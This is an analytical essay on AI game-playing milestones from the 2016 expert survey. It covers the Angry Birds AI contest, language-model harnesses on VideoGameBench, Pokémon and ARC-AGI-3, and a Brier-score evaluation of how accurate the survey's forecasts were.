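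Stephenson and colleagues point out that a program like this depends on its designer's list of strategies and does poorly when a level needs one that isn't on the list.

Some of these strategies may not have helped much. The organisers give every team a "naive" program that fires at a random pig, choosing the low or high arc at random. On 42 levels from the original game, which teams could study in advance, the naive program outscored six of the ten 2017 entries, including BamBirds and IHSEV, the previous year's winner and runner-up. It had two hours for each set of 21 levels and chooses shots quickly, so it probably made many more attempts than the other entries. A separate analysis of the 2016 entries found that faster programs tended to score higher.

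IHSEV, from an engineering school in Brest, instead builds a copy of the level in a physics simulator, tries many shots there, and picks the one that kills the most pigs. This method can find solutions that no designer thought of. But such a copy never quite matches the real game, as Felix Andrews found at the first contest.

IHSEV led in the rounds before the final in both 2016 and 2017, then lost both finals. In 2016 it outscored BamBirds by 470,940 to 280,390 in the quarter-final but lost the final by 288,720 to 451,250. Wolter and colleagues attribute the loss to more complicated levels in later rounds, where simulation errors matter more. The 2017 result fits this explanation, but each final has only eight levels, and Stephenson and colleagues say that swapping the 2017 semi-final and final levels might have produced a different champion.

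Reinforcement learning programs have done worst. AngryBNU, from Beijing Normal University, used a deep learning method suited to continuous choices such as launch angles. It scored 1,382,540 on the 42 known levels, slightly behind IHSEV, but zero in the 2017 contest. The organisers concluded that it had fitted the known levels too closely.

DQ-Birds, a deep Q-network trained on about 115,000 game situations, was the best of the learning programs. In the last quarter-final it entered, it solved three of the eight levels and scored 185,869, while the leading program scored 405,260. According to *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post that appears to quote the organisers, no deep learning program had ever reached a semi-final.

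BamBirds won again in 2019. The 2021 champion, Agent X, was a copy of that program with one setting changed so that it explored more. Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University had found the weakness in BamBirds' public code, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions*. Agent X beat the newer BamBirds by 257,330 to 168,290 in the final, after losing to it by 270,200 to 312,910 in the previous round. Progress at the top must have been slow if a slightly altered two-year-old program could still win.

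### People against programs

People won the first challenge in 2012, as The Leader reported from Sydney. Stephenson and colleagues describe the next five:

| Year | Contest winner | Challenge against people |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A program with several strategies | Half of the people beat the best program |
| 2014 | Datalab | A third of the people beat the best program |
| 2015 | Datalab | The best program ranked among the top eighth of the people |
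| 2016 | BamBirds | The best program again ranked among the top eighth |
| 2017 | Eagle's Wing | 44 of 45 people beat every program |

Up to 2016, the programs seemed to be closing in. Then the organisers made the challenge levels much harder, and the programs' results collapsed:

| Player | Levels solved (of 4) | Score in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Rudolph, the best human | not given | 178,290 |
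| PlanA+ | 3 | 73,540 |
| IHSEV | 3 | 71,020 |
| Eagle's Wing | 2 | 43,830 |
| Angry-HEX | 1 | 22,920 |

The best program scored 41% as many points as Sebastian Rudolph, a computer scientist. TU Dresden congratulated him on "saving the honour of mankind" in *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017).

The new levels tested what the organisers call creative reasoning more than earlier challenges had, and the programs themselves had not become worse at the game. The survey's milestone requires a program to play "new levels" but doesn't specify how difficult they should be. Organisers who want to find programs' weaknesses will keep designing levels that exploit them, so a program could improve every year and still look no closer to the milestone.

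It also helps to explain a contradiction in the published accounts. Wolter and colleagues write that programs have not defeated even average human players, but if the best program ranked in the top eighth in 2015 and 2016, it must have beaten most of the participants. On traditional levels, the best programs were already better than a typical conference visitor. The statement by Wolter and colleagues fits the 2017 results much better than the earlier ones.

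People kept winning after 2017. *Hi-Phy* (2021) reports, based on the challenge held after every contest, that no approach had outperformed humans. In July 2019, almost exactly the date of the survey's pooled median forecast, *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019) asked whether AI could overtake people that year. BamBirds won the contest that summer, but AI did not overtake people, and the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* (2019) said that beating human champions would "still take some time".

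The contest was still running in 2022, when IJCAI's *Competitions* (2022) again gave its long-term goal as playing new levels better than the best humans. IJCAI's *Competitions* (2026) does not list the contest.

### Why new levels are hard

Most programs look for the best shot with the current bird, so the organisers design "deceptive" levels where this approach works poorly. In one level from the 2017 quarter-finals, stone blocks resting on wood protect a pig. A person can see that destroying the wood will bring the stones down and leave the pig exposed for the next bird. None of the ten programs solved the level. They mostly fired at pigs and TNT, as they had on ordinary levels.

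To solve it, a program has to assign value to a first shot that kills nothing. It therefore has to predict reasonably well where the stones will land, then use that prediction to make a second one, so any error in the first carries over. Stephenson and colleagues observe that people plan such sequences without knowing exactly how the first shot will turn out. A person only needs to know that the stones will be out of the way, not where each one will come to rest.

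Stephenson, Renz and Ge showed in a 2020 paper that deciding whether an Angry Birds level can be solved is NP-hard, and harder still in some versions of the game. Their basic method was to turn a logic puzzle into a level that has a solution only if the puzzle does. A fast method for solving every level would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

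This result concerns arbitrarily large levels built to encode a puzzle. It rules out a fast program that solves every possible level, but the milestone doesn't require one. Contest levels typically need two to five shots, and the proof doesn't show that levels of this size are hard for a computer. It also can't explain why programs lose to people, who face the same levels.

Renz's group also built tests that separate physical reasoning from other skills the contest requires, such as deciding which level to retry. Hi-Phy uses Angry Birds tasks designed to test individual physical skills, with many generated variations of each. Phy-Q covers 15 basic physical situations and tests whether a program can handle variations of a familiar layout and whether it can apply the same physical rule in an unfamiliar one. Learning programs could do well on the variations but generally failed on the unfamiliar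 layouts, and all programs were far below human level.

The group's NovPhy test changes the game itself by applying eight kinds of novelty to five physical situations. People again did far better than the programs, and even programs that could adapt usually needed longer than people to do so. The contest added a similar track, in which programs had to detect new objects or altered properties and adjust their play.

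### Too hard, or too few people trying?

Progress may have been slow because predicting physical events is very hard for machines, or because the groups that could have solved the problem didn't try. The survey question was only about feasibility, so if the milestone is unmet just because nobody spent the money, the researchers' forecast may have been right.

People who have worked on the game mostly think it is hard. Stephenson and colleagues called the survey's three-year forecast "a severe underestimation" of the challenges. Wolter and colleagues were still pessimistic in 2023, arguing that programs like theirs run in a fixed sequence, from seeing to planning to shooting, and can't reconsider when a plan fails. They want the parts to keep exchanging information until the program settles on a shot.

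The main experiment gives this idea only slight support. BamBirds normally considers certain risky shots only when it has run out of better ones. Given five minutes per level on 131 past contest levels, it failed to solve 32, while a version that always considered the risky shots failed to solve 36. The four-level difference could easily be due to chance, and holding back risky shots is very different from reconsidering a plan. BamBirds' overall solve rate, about three-quarters of the levels, may be more informative.

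The failure of physics simulators is better evidence that Angry Birds is hard for AI. Several teams tried simulators over many years, and the simulators worked for simple scenes but became unreliable in complicated ones. The Phy-Q results are also evidence of difficulty, because the programs had plenty of variations to train on and still did not learn the general rules.

But the evidence that few well-funded groups tried is also strong. In 2017, academic teams entered nine of the ten programs, and the tenth came from the University of Alberta and the company Zazzle. Students wrote much of BamBirds for projects and theses. The organisers had to increase the contest computers' memory from 4 to 8 gigabytes to run AngryBNU. By comparison, DeepMind used hundreds of AI chips to train AlphaStar.

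Learning programs also had few levels to practise on. The 2017 teams had 42 benchmark levels for testing their programs, and even in CoinRun, a much simpler game, 100 training levels were far too few. AngryBNU's zero is roughly what one might expect with so little variety, so it only weakly supports the organisers' view that deep learning isn't enough on its own.

Practice was also slow because the contest software, unlike an Atari emulator, runs in real time even outside the contest. If each shot takes 30 seconds (an invented but plausible figure), a million shots take almost a year on one machine. A well-funded lab could have avoided this problem by running thousands of games at once or by building a faster imitation of the game. An open-source clone and programs that generated levels for it already existed.

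Both explanations can be true. The game is too hard for a small team using hand-written rules and an approximate simulator, but nobody seems to have tested whether it is too hard for a large laboratory. The lack of resources probably explains more of the learning programs' failure, because they had far less practice than the successful Atari and StarCraft programs. It explains less of the simulators' failure, because their main problem was inaccuracy.

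Researchers could distinguish between the explanations without a full-scale attempt by training the same program on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 generated levels, then testing it on new levels designed by humans. If its scores kept rising with more levels, a lack of practice would be a large part of the problem. If they levelled off well below human scores, and larger networks didn't help, that would suggest physical prediction needs a different method.

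Another useful test would be to give a program the game's exact physics and let it try shots before choosing one. If it then beat strong human players, the main obstacle would be predicting the results of shots. If it still lost, the problem would be searching through the enormous number of possible shots. A win by this program would not meet the milestone fairly, because people can't rehearse their shots in a perfect copy of the game.

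The decisive test would be a serious attempt by a leading laboratory, followed by a match against expert players on new levels. A win would show that the task is feasible now, but not whether it was feasible in mid-2019, because the laboratory would have newer methods and faster chips. To judge the original forecast, researchers would have to use only what was available then.

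## General-purpose models playing unfamiliar games, 2023 to 2026

The most general game task in the 2016 survey was to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play. A program built for one game is not enough, because the game isn't known in advance. The pooled median forecast was late 2028. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and received about 250 answers per task. Six tasks had a pooled median more than ten years away, and the random game was not one of them.

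Most Atari programs begin training on each game with random weights, but language models start with knowledge from huge amounts of web text, and many now accept images. Such a model can recognise a locked door and predict that it needs a key. But its training text may also include a complete guide to the game, so a good score doesn't show whether it learned to play or recalled what to do.

### How a language model plays

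A language model can't press a button, so it needs a harness, the software that connects it to the game. The harness repeats these steps:

1. It sends the model a screenshot or a text description of the game, along with some record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and a command, such as "press A".
3. The harness carries out the command and captures the next screen.
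4. It saves some of the history and the model's notes for the next turn.

According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness also provides tools, organises planning and decides how often to call the model.

The last step matters most for learning. Unlike the deep Q-network, a language model normally keeps the same weights during a game, so it can use a discovery on later turns only if the text it receives includes it. If the model works out on turn 40 that a blue switch opens a gate, and the harness leaves this out of the text for turn 41, the model has to work it out again.

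### VideoGameBench

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could finish popular games from the 1990s. Its ten test games include Doom II, Civilization, Kirby's Dream Land and The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, plus three that the researchers keep secret. The model receives the screen, a short description of the goal and controls, its last few observations and a notepad that it can update after every step. The rules forbid maps drawn over the screen, data from the emulator's memory and human hints.

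The score is the share of the game completed. The researchers took screenshots of the ends of levels from YouTube walkthroughs, and their software checks whether the model's screen matches one. For example, if the last match appears 30 minutes into a two-hour walkthrough, the model has completed 25% of the game. The researchers capped the playing time for each game and also stopped runs that were making too little progress.

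The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48%. Each reached one checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, 4.8% of the way through, and none in the other nine games.

Most of the games continue while the model is thinking, so its command may be out of date by the time it arrives. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a Lite version, with three test games that pause for each decision. The models played noticeably better, but the best score was only 1.6%, again from a single checkpoint in Kirby.

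The models also struggled with basic control. In a practice game that involves dragging markers along a path, Claude managed one of ten and Gemini none, while one of the researchers completed all the practice games through the same interface. In Link's Awakening, every model noticed that the exit was at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing. In Doom II, one model fired all its ammunition at an enemy that was already dead, and another overwrote its notes about where it had been and kept going back and forth between the same areas.

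These results are for models from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published later scores for the full benchmark. The much stronger models of 2026 might do far better.

### The Pokémon runs

Gemini 2.5 Pro never reached the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench. In May 2025 it finished Pokémon Blue, a very similar game, on a public livestream. Both games wait for the player's input, so response speed doesn't explain the difference.

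Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemini's result to the harness. Joel Z, who ran the livestream, gave Gemini special tools for finding routes and managing its memory. He also changed the harness several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions. Even with this help, Gemini was far slower than a person and kept repeating strange mistakes, according to AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, which summarizes the views of the games researcher Julian Togelius. David Hershey ran a similar stream for Claude, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as another set-up that gave the model help their rules would not allow.

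By 2026, models needed less help:

| Model | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pokémon Blue | Route-finding and memory tools, screen overlays, hints | Finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pokémon Crystal | Screen image, goal, controls, notepad | No checkpoint reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pokémon FireRed | Game seen only through images | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5 | Pokémon FireRed | Screenshots | Finished |

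The GPT-5.6 Sol result comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the Claude Fable 5 result comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for building harnesses. OpenAI and Strands Agents could both benefit from good results, and neither describes the whole harness. The term "vision-only" also doesn't specify what notes and tools the model had.

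*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic way to separate the model's effect on performance from the harness's. It uses six popular games and lets researchers switch the harness's perception, memory and reasoning modules on or off. But these games, like Pokémon, have the drawback that a model may have read about them in detail.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation avoided this problem by hiring developers to make new games. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games, 110 of them private. The games themselves are new, whereas the Gym Retro contest tested programs on new levels of Sonic.

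Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can also click on a square. Nothing moves until she acts. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win, so she has to find out by experimenting, then use what she has learned on later, harder levels.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep acquired knowledge from helping players. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels.

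Ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions. A game could go into the set only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs, compared with a human baseline:

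level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Fast play on some levels can't make up for unfinished ones.

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels. A model finishes the first level in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%, and its game score is:

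(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

A model or person that fully understood three of the five levels could therefore get a low score. OpenAI used the official gameplay records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Before the full release, the foundation held a small contest on three hidden games in 2025. The winner, at 12.58%, used reinforcement learning and a convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen. It mostly explored as many actions as it could in the hope of finding a winning combination. General-purpose models did much worse at first on the full benchmark, then improved quickly:

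| 2026 | Model | Score on private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
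| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The March score is from the April revision of the foundation's paper. Progress was not steady even within this period. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both slightly below the older Opus 4.6.

The scores for October and November come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter result, so the other recent scores may also come from that harness. They should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

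Many smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games. Evidently, a model that is good at finding rules from examples can still be bad at finding them through play.

### Why the harness made such a difference

The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and treats every company's model alike. Models normally reason privately before they answer, but this harness discards that reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July, it found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early discoveries.

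OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

The Provider Adapter harness makes these features available during ARC Prize's own tests. The table gives some of Astra's results from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

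| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. It also cost less to run with memory, because it didn't have to keep reinterpreting the game. The 99.9% run with memory cost about $18,800, and the 62.7% run without it cost about $26,100.

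François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one variant of a public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers had built while working on three other public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness contained human ideas about how to play that suited some games, whereas the Provider Adapter only helps the model retain information.

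The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with Sol, because both played under the same conditions. On that score, the result rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in two months. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% mixes the model's improvement with the harness's. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison.

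The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, and the random-game milestone doesn't require a program to forget its own. ARC Prize partly disagrees, because it thinks a future general AI should also be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests. ARC Prize does not verify scores that people report for their own harnesses, and it has shown that a program replaying human moves can score 100% on the public games.

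### How close is this to the random game?

Astra is well past novice level on this kind of game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median successful person finished a game in 8.1 minutes. If Astra's actions had taken as long as a person's, it would typically have finished in less than ten minutes, including the time it spent discovering the rules.

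But ARC-AGI-3 is a poor sample of computer games. Every game in it is turn-based, has fixed rules and uses the same small grid, whereas a game picked at random could easily be a racing game or a 3D shooter, where the player has to judge distances and react in a fraction of a second. Under the official set-up, the model receives the grid as text, so it doesn't have to interpret a picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) turns the logic of five of the games into short strings of text to test how hard they are without spatial reasoning. *VISTA* (2026) instead provides a harness that lets models work from images.

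Ordinary games provide some evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the end of the model's training data. The model therefore could not have memorised the game, though it had probably read a lot about the first Slay the Spire. The game is turn-based, and people tend to share impressive wins more readily than failures. Epoch AI runs a more controlled test with the card game Earthborne Rangers. It usually gives a model ten playthroughs and takes the best score from the last two, so the model has far more practice than the milestone allows.

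In November 2025, forecasters did not expect models to master real-time games soon. On the page for Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), 40 forecasters expected the best average score on a selected subset of VideoGameBench to be 48.5% by January 2028, with a range from 23.5% to 80.4%. These forecasts came before the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3.

The random-game milestone therefore remains unmet as worded. No published test appears to have drawn games at random from the full range of computer games, given a model ten minutes with each, and compared it with novices. A well-resourced laboratory could probably meet the milestone now for turn-based games. The evidence is much weaker for real-time games, where the main obstacle may be slow responses rather than difficulty working out the rules. Using a slower model for strategy and a smaller network for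 fast reactions might solve this problem, but this is speculative.

### "No game-specific knowledge" after the web

When AI Impacts wrote its Atari milestones in 2016, "no game-specific knowledge" meant that programmers could not build in the rules of Montezuma's Revenge or tell the program to look for a key. A judge could check this by reading the code, since the network started with random weights.

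Nobody writes those rules into a language model either, but its training data probably includes them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides to virtually every video game are online and may end up in training data despite their precautions. The model meets the restriction if that covers only what programmers deliberately build in, but almost certainly violates it on famous games if any knowledge of the game counts. Outsiders can't determine how much information about a game the model contains by inspecting its billions of weights.

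The Metaculus question shows how this can muddle a forecast. In November 2025, its 62 forecasters expected AI to learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes by late April 2026, and no public result seems to settle it. A language model might already know the route to the first key and need only to follow it, which is a different achievement from discovering the route, as an Atari program would need to do.

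A model can still struggle to play a game when its training data included guides to it. The models of early 2025 had probably been trained on guides to Link's Awakening and Doom II, yet they could barely get started in either game. Success on a famous game is therefore still meaningful, but because of the model's prior knowledge, it is weak evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar one.

Private games are better evidence but don't solve the problem completely. A company can train its model on thousands of imitations of ARC-AGI-3 without seeing any of the hidden games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not companies intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, which nobody had given it. The foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones to make such training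 less useful.

The random-game milestone explicitly allows training on other games, so this kind of practice would not break its rules. But it would make the ARC-AGI-3 scores a worse guide to the milestone, because practice on thousands of small grid puzzles may not help much with a racing game. The wording also leaves a loophole, because it limits how long a program may play the chosen game beforehand but not whether it may read walkthroughs.

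## How accurate the forecasts were

For four of the survey's five video-game tasks, no program has publicly succeeded, and judges disagree about whether any has done the fifth, playing all Atari games. An unmet milestone doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was bad, since someone who gives an event a 30% chance expects it not to happen. The forecasts' accuracy depends largely on how likely the researchers thought each milestone was by a given date.

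### Levermore's scoring of the survey

Patrick Levermore checked the accuracy of the forecasts for all 32 tasks in Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, in February 2023. He used only the fixed-probability answers (the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance), because the earliest date in the fixed-year question was ten years after the survey, so nobody could score those answers until 2026.

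Nobody can observe feasibility directly, so Levermore counted a task as feasible at a given date if someone publicly did it within the following year, the maximum time the survey allowed a laboratory to build the program. He was writing about six and a half years after the survey, so he scored the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after it.

He also needed a single probability for each task. He took the highest of the three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) whose median date had passed, rather than fitting a curve. For StarCraft, the median dates were two, five and ten years away, so after five and a half years he scored the forecast as 50%. For all Atari games, they were five, ten and fifteen years away, so he scored it as 10%. He also used 10% for any task whose 10% date was still in the future.

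Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

He first published a score of 0.19, then corrected it in March 2023 after changing his verdicts on StarCraft and on a task in which a program must explain its moves in a game to a layman. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The explanation task had a 10% forecast, so counting it as done raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over the 32 tasks, that increase adds 0.025 to the score, which is the whole correction.

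Levermore compared the 0.21 with what the researchers would have scored if they had expected everything sooner or later:

| Forecast dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| As forecast | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

He concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace fairly well. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first.

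That evidence is weaker than it looks. Levermore tried only one shuffle, and under his rounding the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. The gap is small partly because his rounding put 24 tasks at 10%, and six of those were achieved.

### Scoring the five game tasks

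Levermore judged all five video-game tasks unmet. Among the survey's other tasks involving games, he counted poker and the explanation of moves as done, but not beating the best Go players after practising on only as many games as they have. This is how his method scores the five:

| Task | Median years until a 10 / 50 / 90% chance | Probability scored | Squared error if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
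| Angry Birds | 2 / 4 / 6 | 50% | 0.25 |
| StarCraft II | 2 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Half of Atari | 2 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| All Atari | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Random game | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10% | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.77, which divided by five gives a Brier score of 0.154. The other 27 tasks average 0.22, so the game forecasts appear more accurate. But Levermore also concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in text generation and coding. Of the tasks forecast at 50%, AI achieved none of the three in games and three of the four in other areas.

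The good score is mostly a result of the rounding. Levermore warned that his method made the researchers look more cautious than they were and penalised them unfairly. Rounding a probability down does worsen the score for a task that happened, but it improves the score for a task that didn't happen.

For Angry Birds, the researchers' median forecasts were a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six. A straight line between those points gives 80% at five and a half years, but Levermore scored the forecast as 50%. Straight lines give 54% each for StarCraft and half of Atari, and 14% each for all Atari and the random game. With these straight-line probabilities, the five tasks score 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything.

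The score also depends on the date chosen. If Levermore had scored the forecasts at six years instead of five and a half, the forecast for Angry Birds would have been 90% instead of 50%, and the score for the five games would have risen from 0.154 to 0.266. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the 2019 survey, prefer to compare outcomes with a fitted curve, partly because with a single deadline, a near miss counts as a complete failure.

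Levermore found that later forecasts would have scored worse over all 32 tasks. They would have scored much better on the five games, however. If every game date had been 1.2 times as far away, the forecasts for StarCraft and half of Atari would have dropped from 50% to 10%, and the game score would have been 0.058. The researchers scored well overall because they were too optimistic about some subjects and too pessimistic about others.

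### The verdict that matters most

On all Atari games, Levermore reached the opposite verdict from Grace, who thought in April 2020 that Agent57 had probably shown the task to be feasible. If he had agreed with her, the squared error for that task would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the score for the five games would have doubled to 0.314. Changing the verdict on Angry Birds, StarCraft or half of Atari would have made no difference, because he scored the forecasts for all three as 50%, so the long argument over whether AlphaStar met the StarCraft milestone doesn't affect the researchers' score.

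Counting the all-Atari-games milestone as met makes the researchers look less accurate, because it was met earlier than they expected. It also weakens the conclusion that progress on games was slower than forecast. The straight-line probabilities add up to about two successes among the five tasks. Zero successes would be a noticeable shortfall. With one success, on a task the researchers had rated among the least likely, the shortfall could easily be bad luck.

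The two judges may have disagreed because they applied different standards, and each could be right by their own. Grace asked whether a well-funded laboratory could extend the result from 57 benchmark games to the rest of the console's games within a year. Levermore asked whether anyone had publicly done so, and there appears to be no published test of Agent57 on every Atari game.

Levermore acknowledged that his rule was conservative, because a task may be feasible even though no one has done it, and a laboratory may keep its success private. He did not try to correct for this by guessing what laboratories could do.

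Zhang and colleagues agreed with Grace. They counted two of the 2016 milestones, poker and all Atari games, as met by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about four. Levermore's list of ten, compiled 13 months later, includes poker but not Atari. Some of the tasks on Levermore's list may have become possible in those 13 months, but both judgments about Atari concern the same program.

### Ten years after the survey

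The researchers who answered the fixed-year question estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years. That deadline passed in June 2026, so their forecasts can now be scored too. Their median answers were 90% for Angry Birds, 70% for StarCraft, 50% for all Atari, 40% for half of Atari and 25% for the random game. Under Levermore's method, the fixed-probability group's medians correspond to 90% for Angry Birds, StarCraft and half of Atari, and 50% for all Atari and the random game.

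The table gives Brier scores for the five tasks under three possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Fixed-year group | Fixed-probability group |
|---|---|---|
| None feasible, or only all Atari | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| All feasible except Angry Birds | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| All five feasible | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In the first row, which is closest to what programs have publicly done, both groups score far worse than 0.25. The other two rows are based on the more generous assumption that a leading laboratory could have beaten the best StarCraft players from video, beaten novices after 20 minutes of Atari and handled a random game, though none has shown this. Because the survey allows an extra year for a laboratory to build the program, a success as late as mid-2027 would also count.

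The fixed-probability group's forecasts for these games could therefore have been very good or very bad, with scores from 0.11 to 0.59. The fixed-year group's range is narrower because its forecasts were less confident. The main drawback of asking about feasibility is that, ten years later, judging the researchers' accuracy still depends on someone's opinion about experiments that nobody has run.

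### What later surveys expected

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about some of the same tasks and collected an average of 36.5 forecasts per task. They also recalculated the 2016 medians using their own method of combining answers.

| Survey and method | Standard | Angry Birds | All Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, original method | Feasible | Mid-2019 | Early 2025 |
| 2016, recalculated | Feasible | Mid-2020 | Late 2033 |
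| 2019 | Achieved and made public | Late 2022 | 2024 |

The first two rows use the same answers, but their medians for all Atari games differ by almost nine years. Both methods start with a gamma curve for each person. The original survey averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' shape values (k) and the median of their scale values (θ), and drew a single curve from those two numbers. They cited evidence that this method is more accurate, and extreme answers affect it less.

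However, the resulting curve may be far from what most respondents think. Suppose three researchers have these invented curves:

| Researcher | k | θ | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 18.4 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 7.7 |

The median k is 4 and the median θ is 5, the same values as in B's curve, so the combined forecast is 18.4 years, even though two of the three researchers expect success within eight. Averaging their probabilities gives about 9.7 years. Agent57 appeared in March 2020, about five years before the date given by the original method and more than 13 years before the date given by the other.

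The changes between surveys are also hard to interpret, because the 2019 question set a stricter standard. It asked when a task would be achieved and made public, while the earlier question asked when it would become feasible. The forecast for all Atari games moved earlier despite the stricter standard, so researchers had almost certainly become more optimistic about that task. The forecast for Angry Birds moved later, but researchers may only have been allowing for the time between a task becoming feasible and someone doing it.

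The Atari forecast improved but still put the milestone too late. By the end of 2019, the best programs were beating the professional reference on more than 50 of the 57 benchmark games. Respondents gave the milestone an even chance by 2024, but five or six months after they answered, DeepMind announced Agent57, which beat the reference on all 57. Respondents may have correctly judged that the last few games were much harder than the rest but underestimated how close a solution was.

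AI Impacts returned to the original standard of feasibility in 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022. In 2023, respondents gave all five game tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, or by late 2033. This is compatible with the original forecast of late 2028 for the random game. But researchers were still forecasting Angry Birds and StarCraft, which the 2016 respondents had expected to be feasible already.

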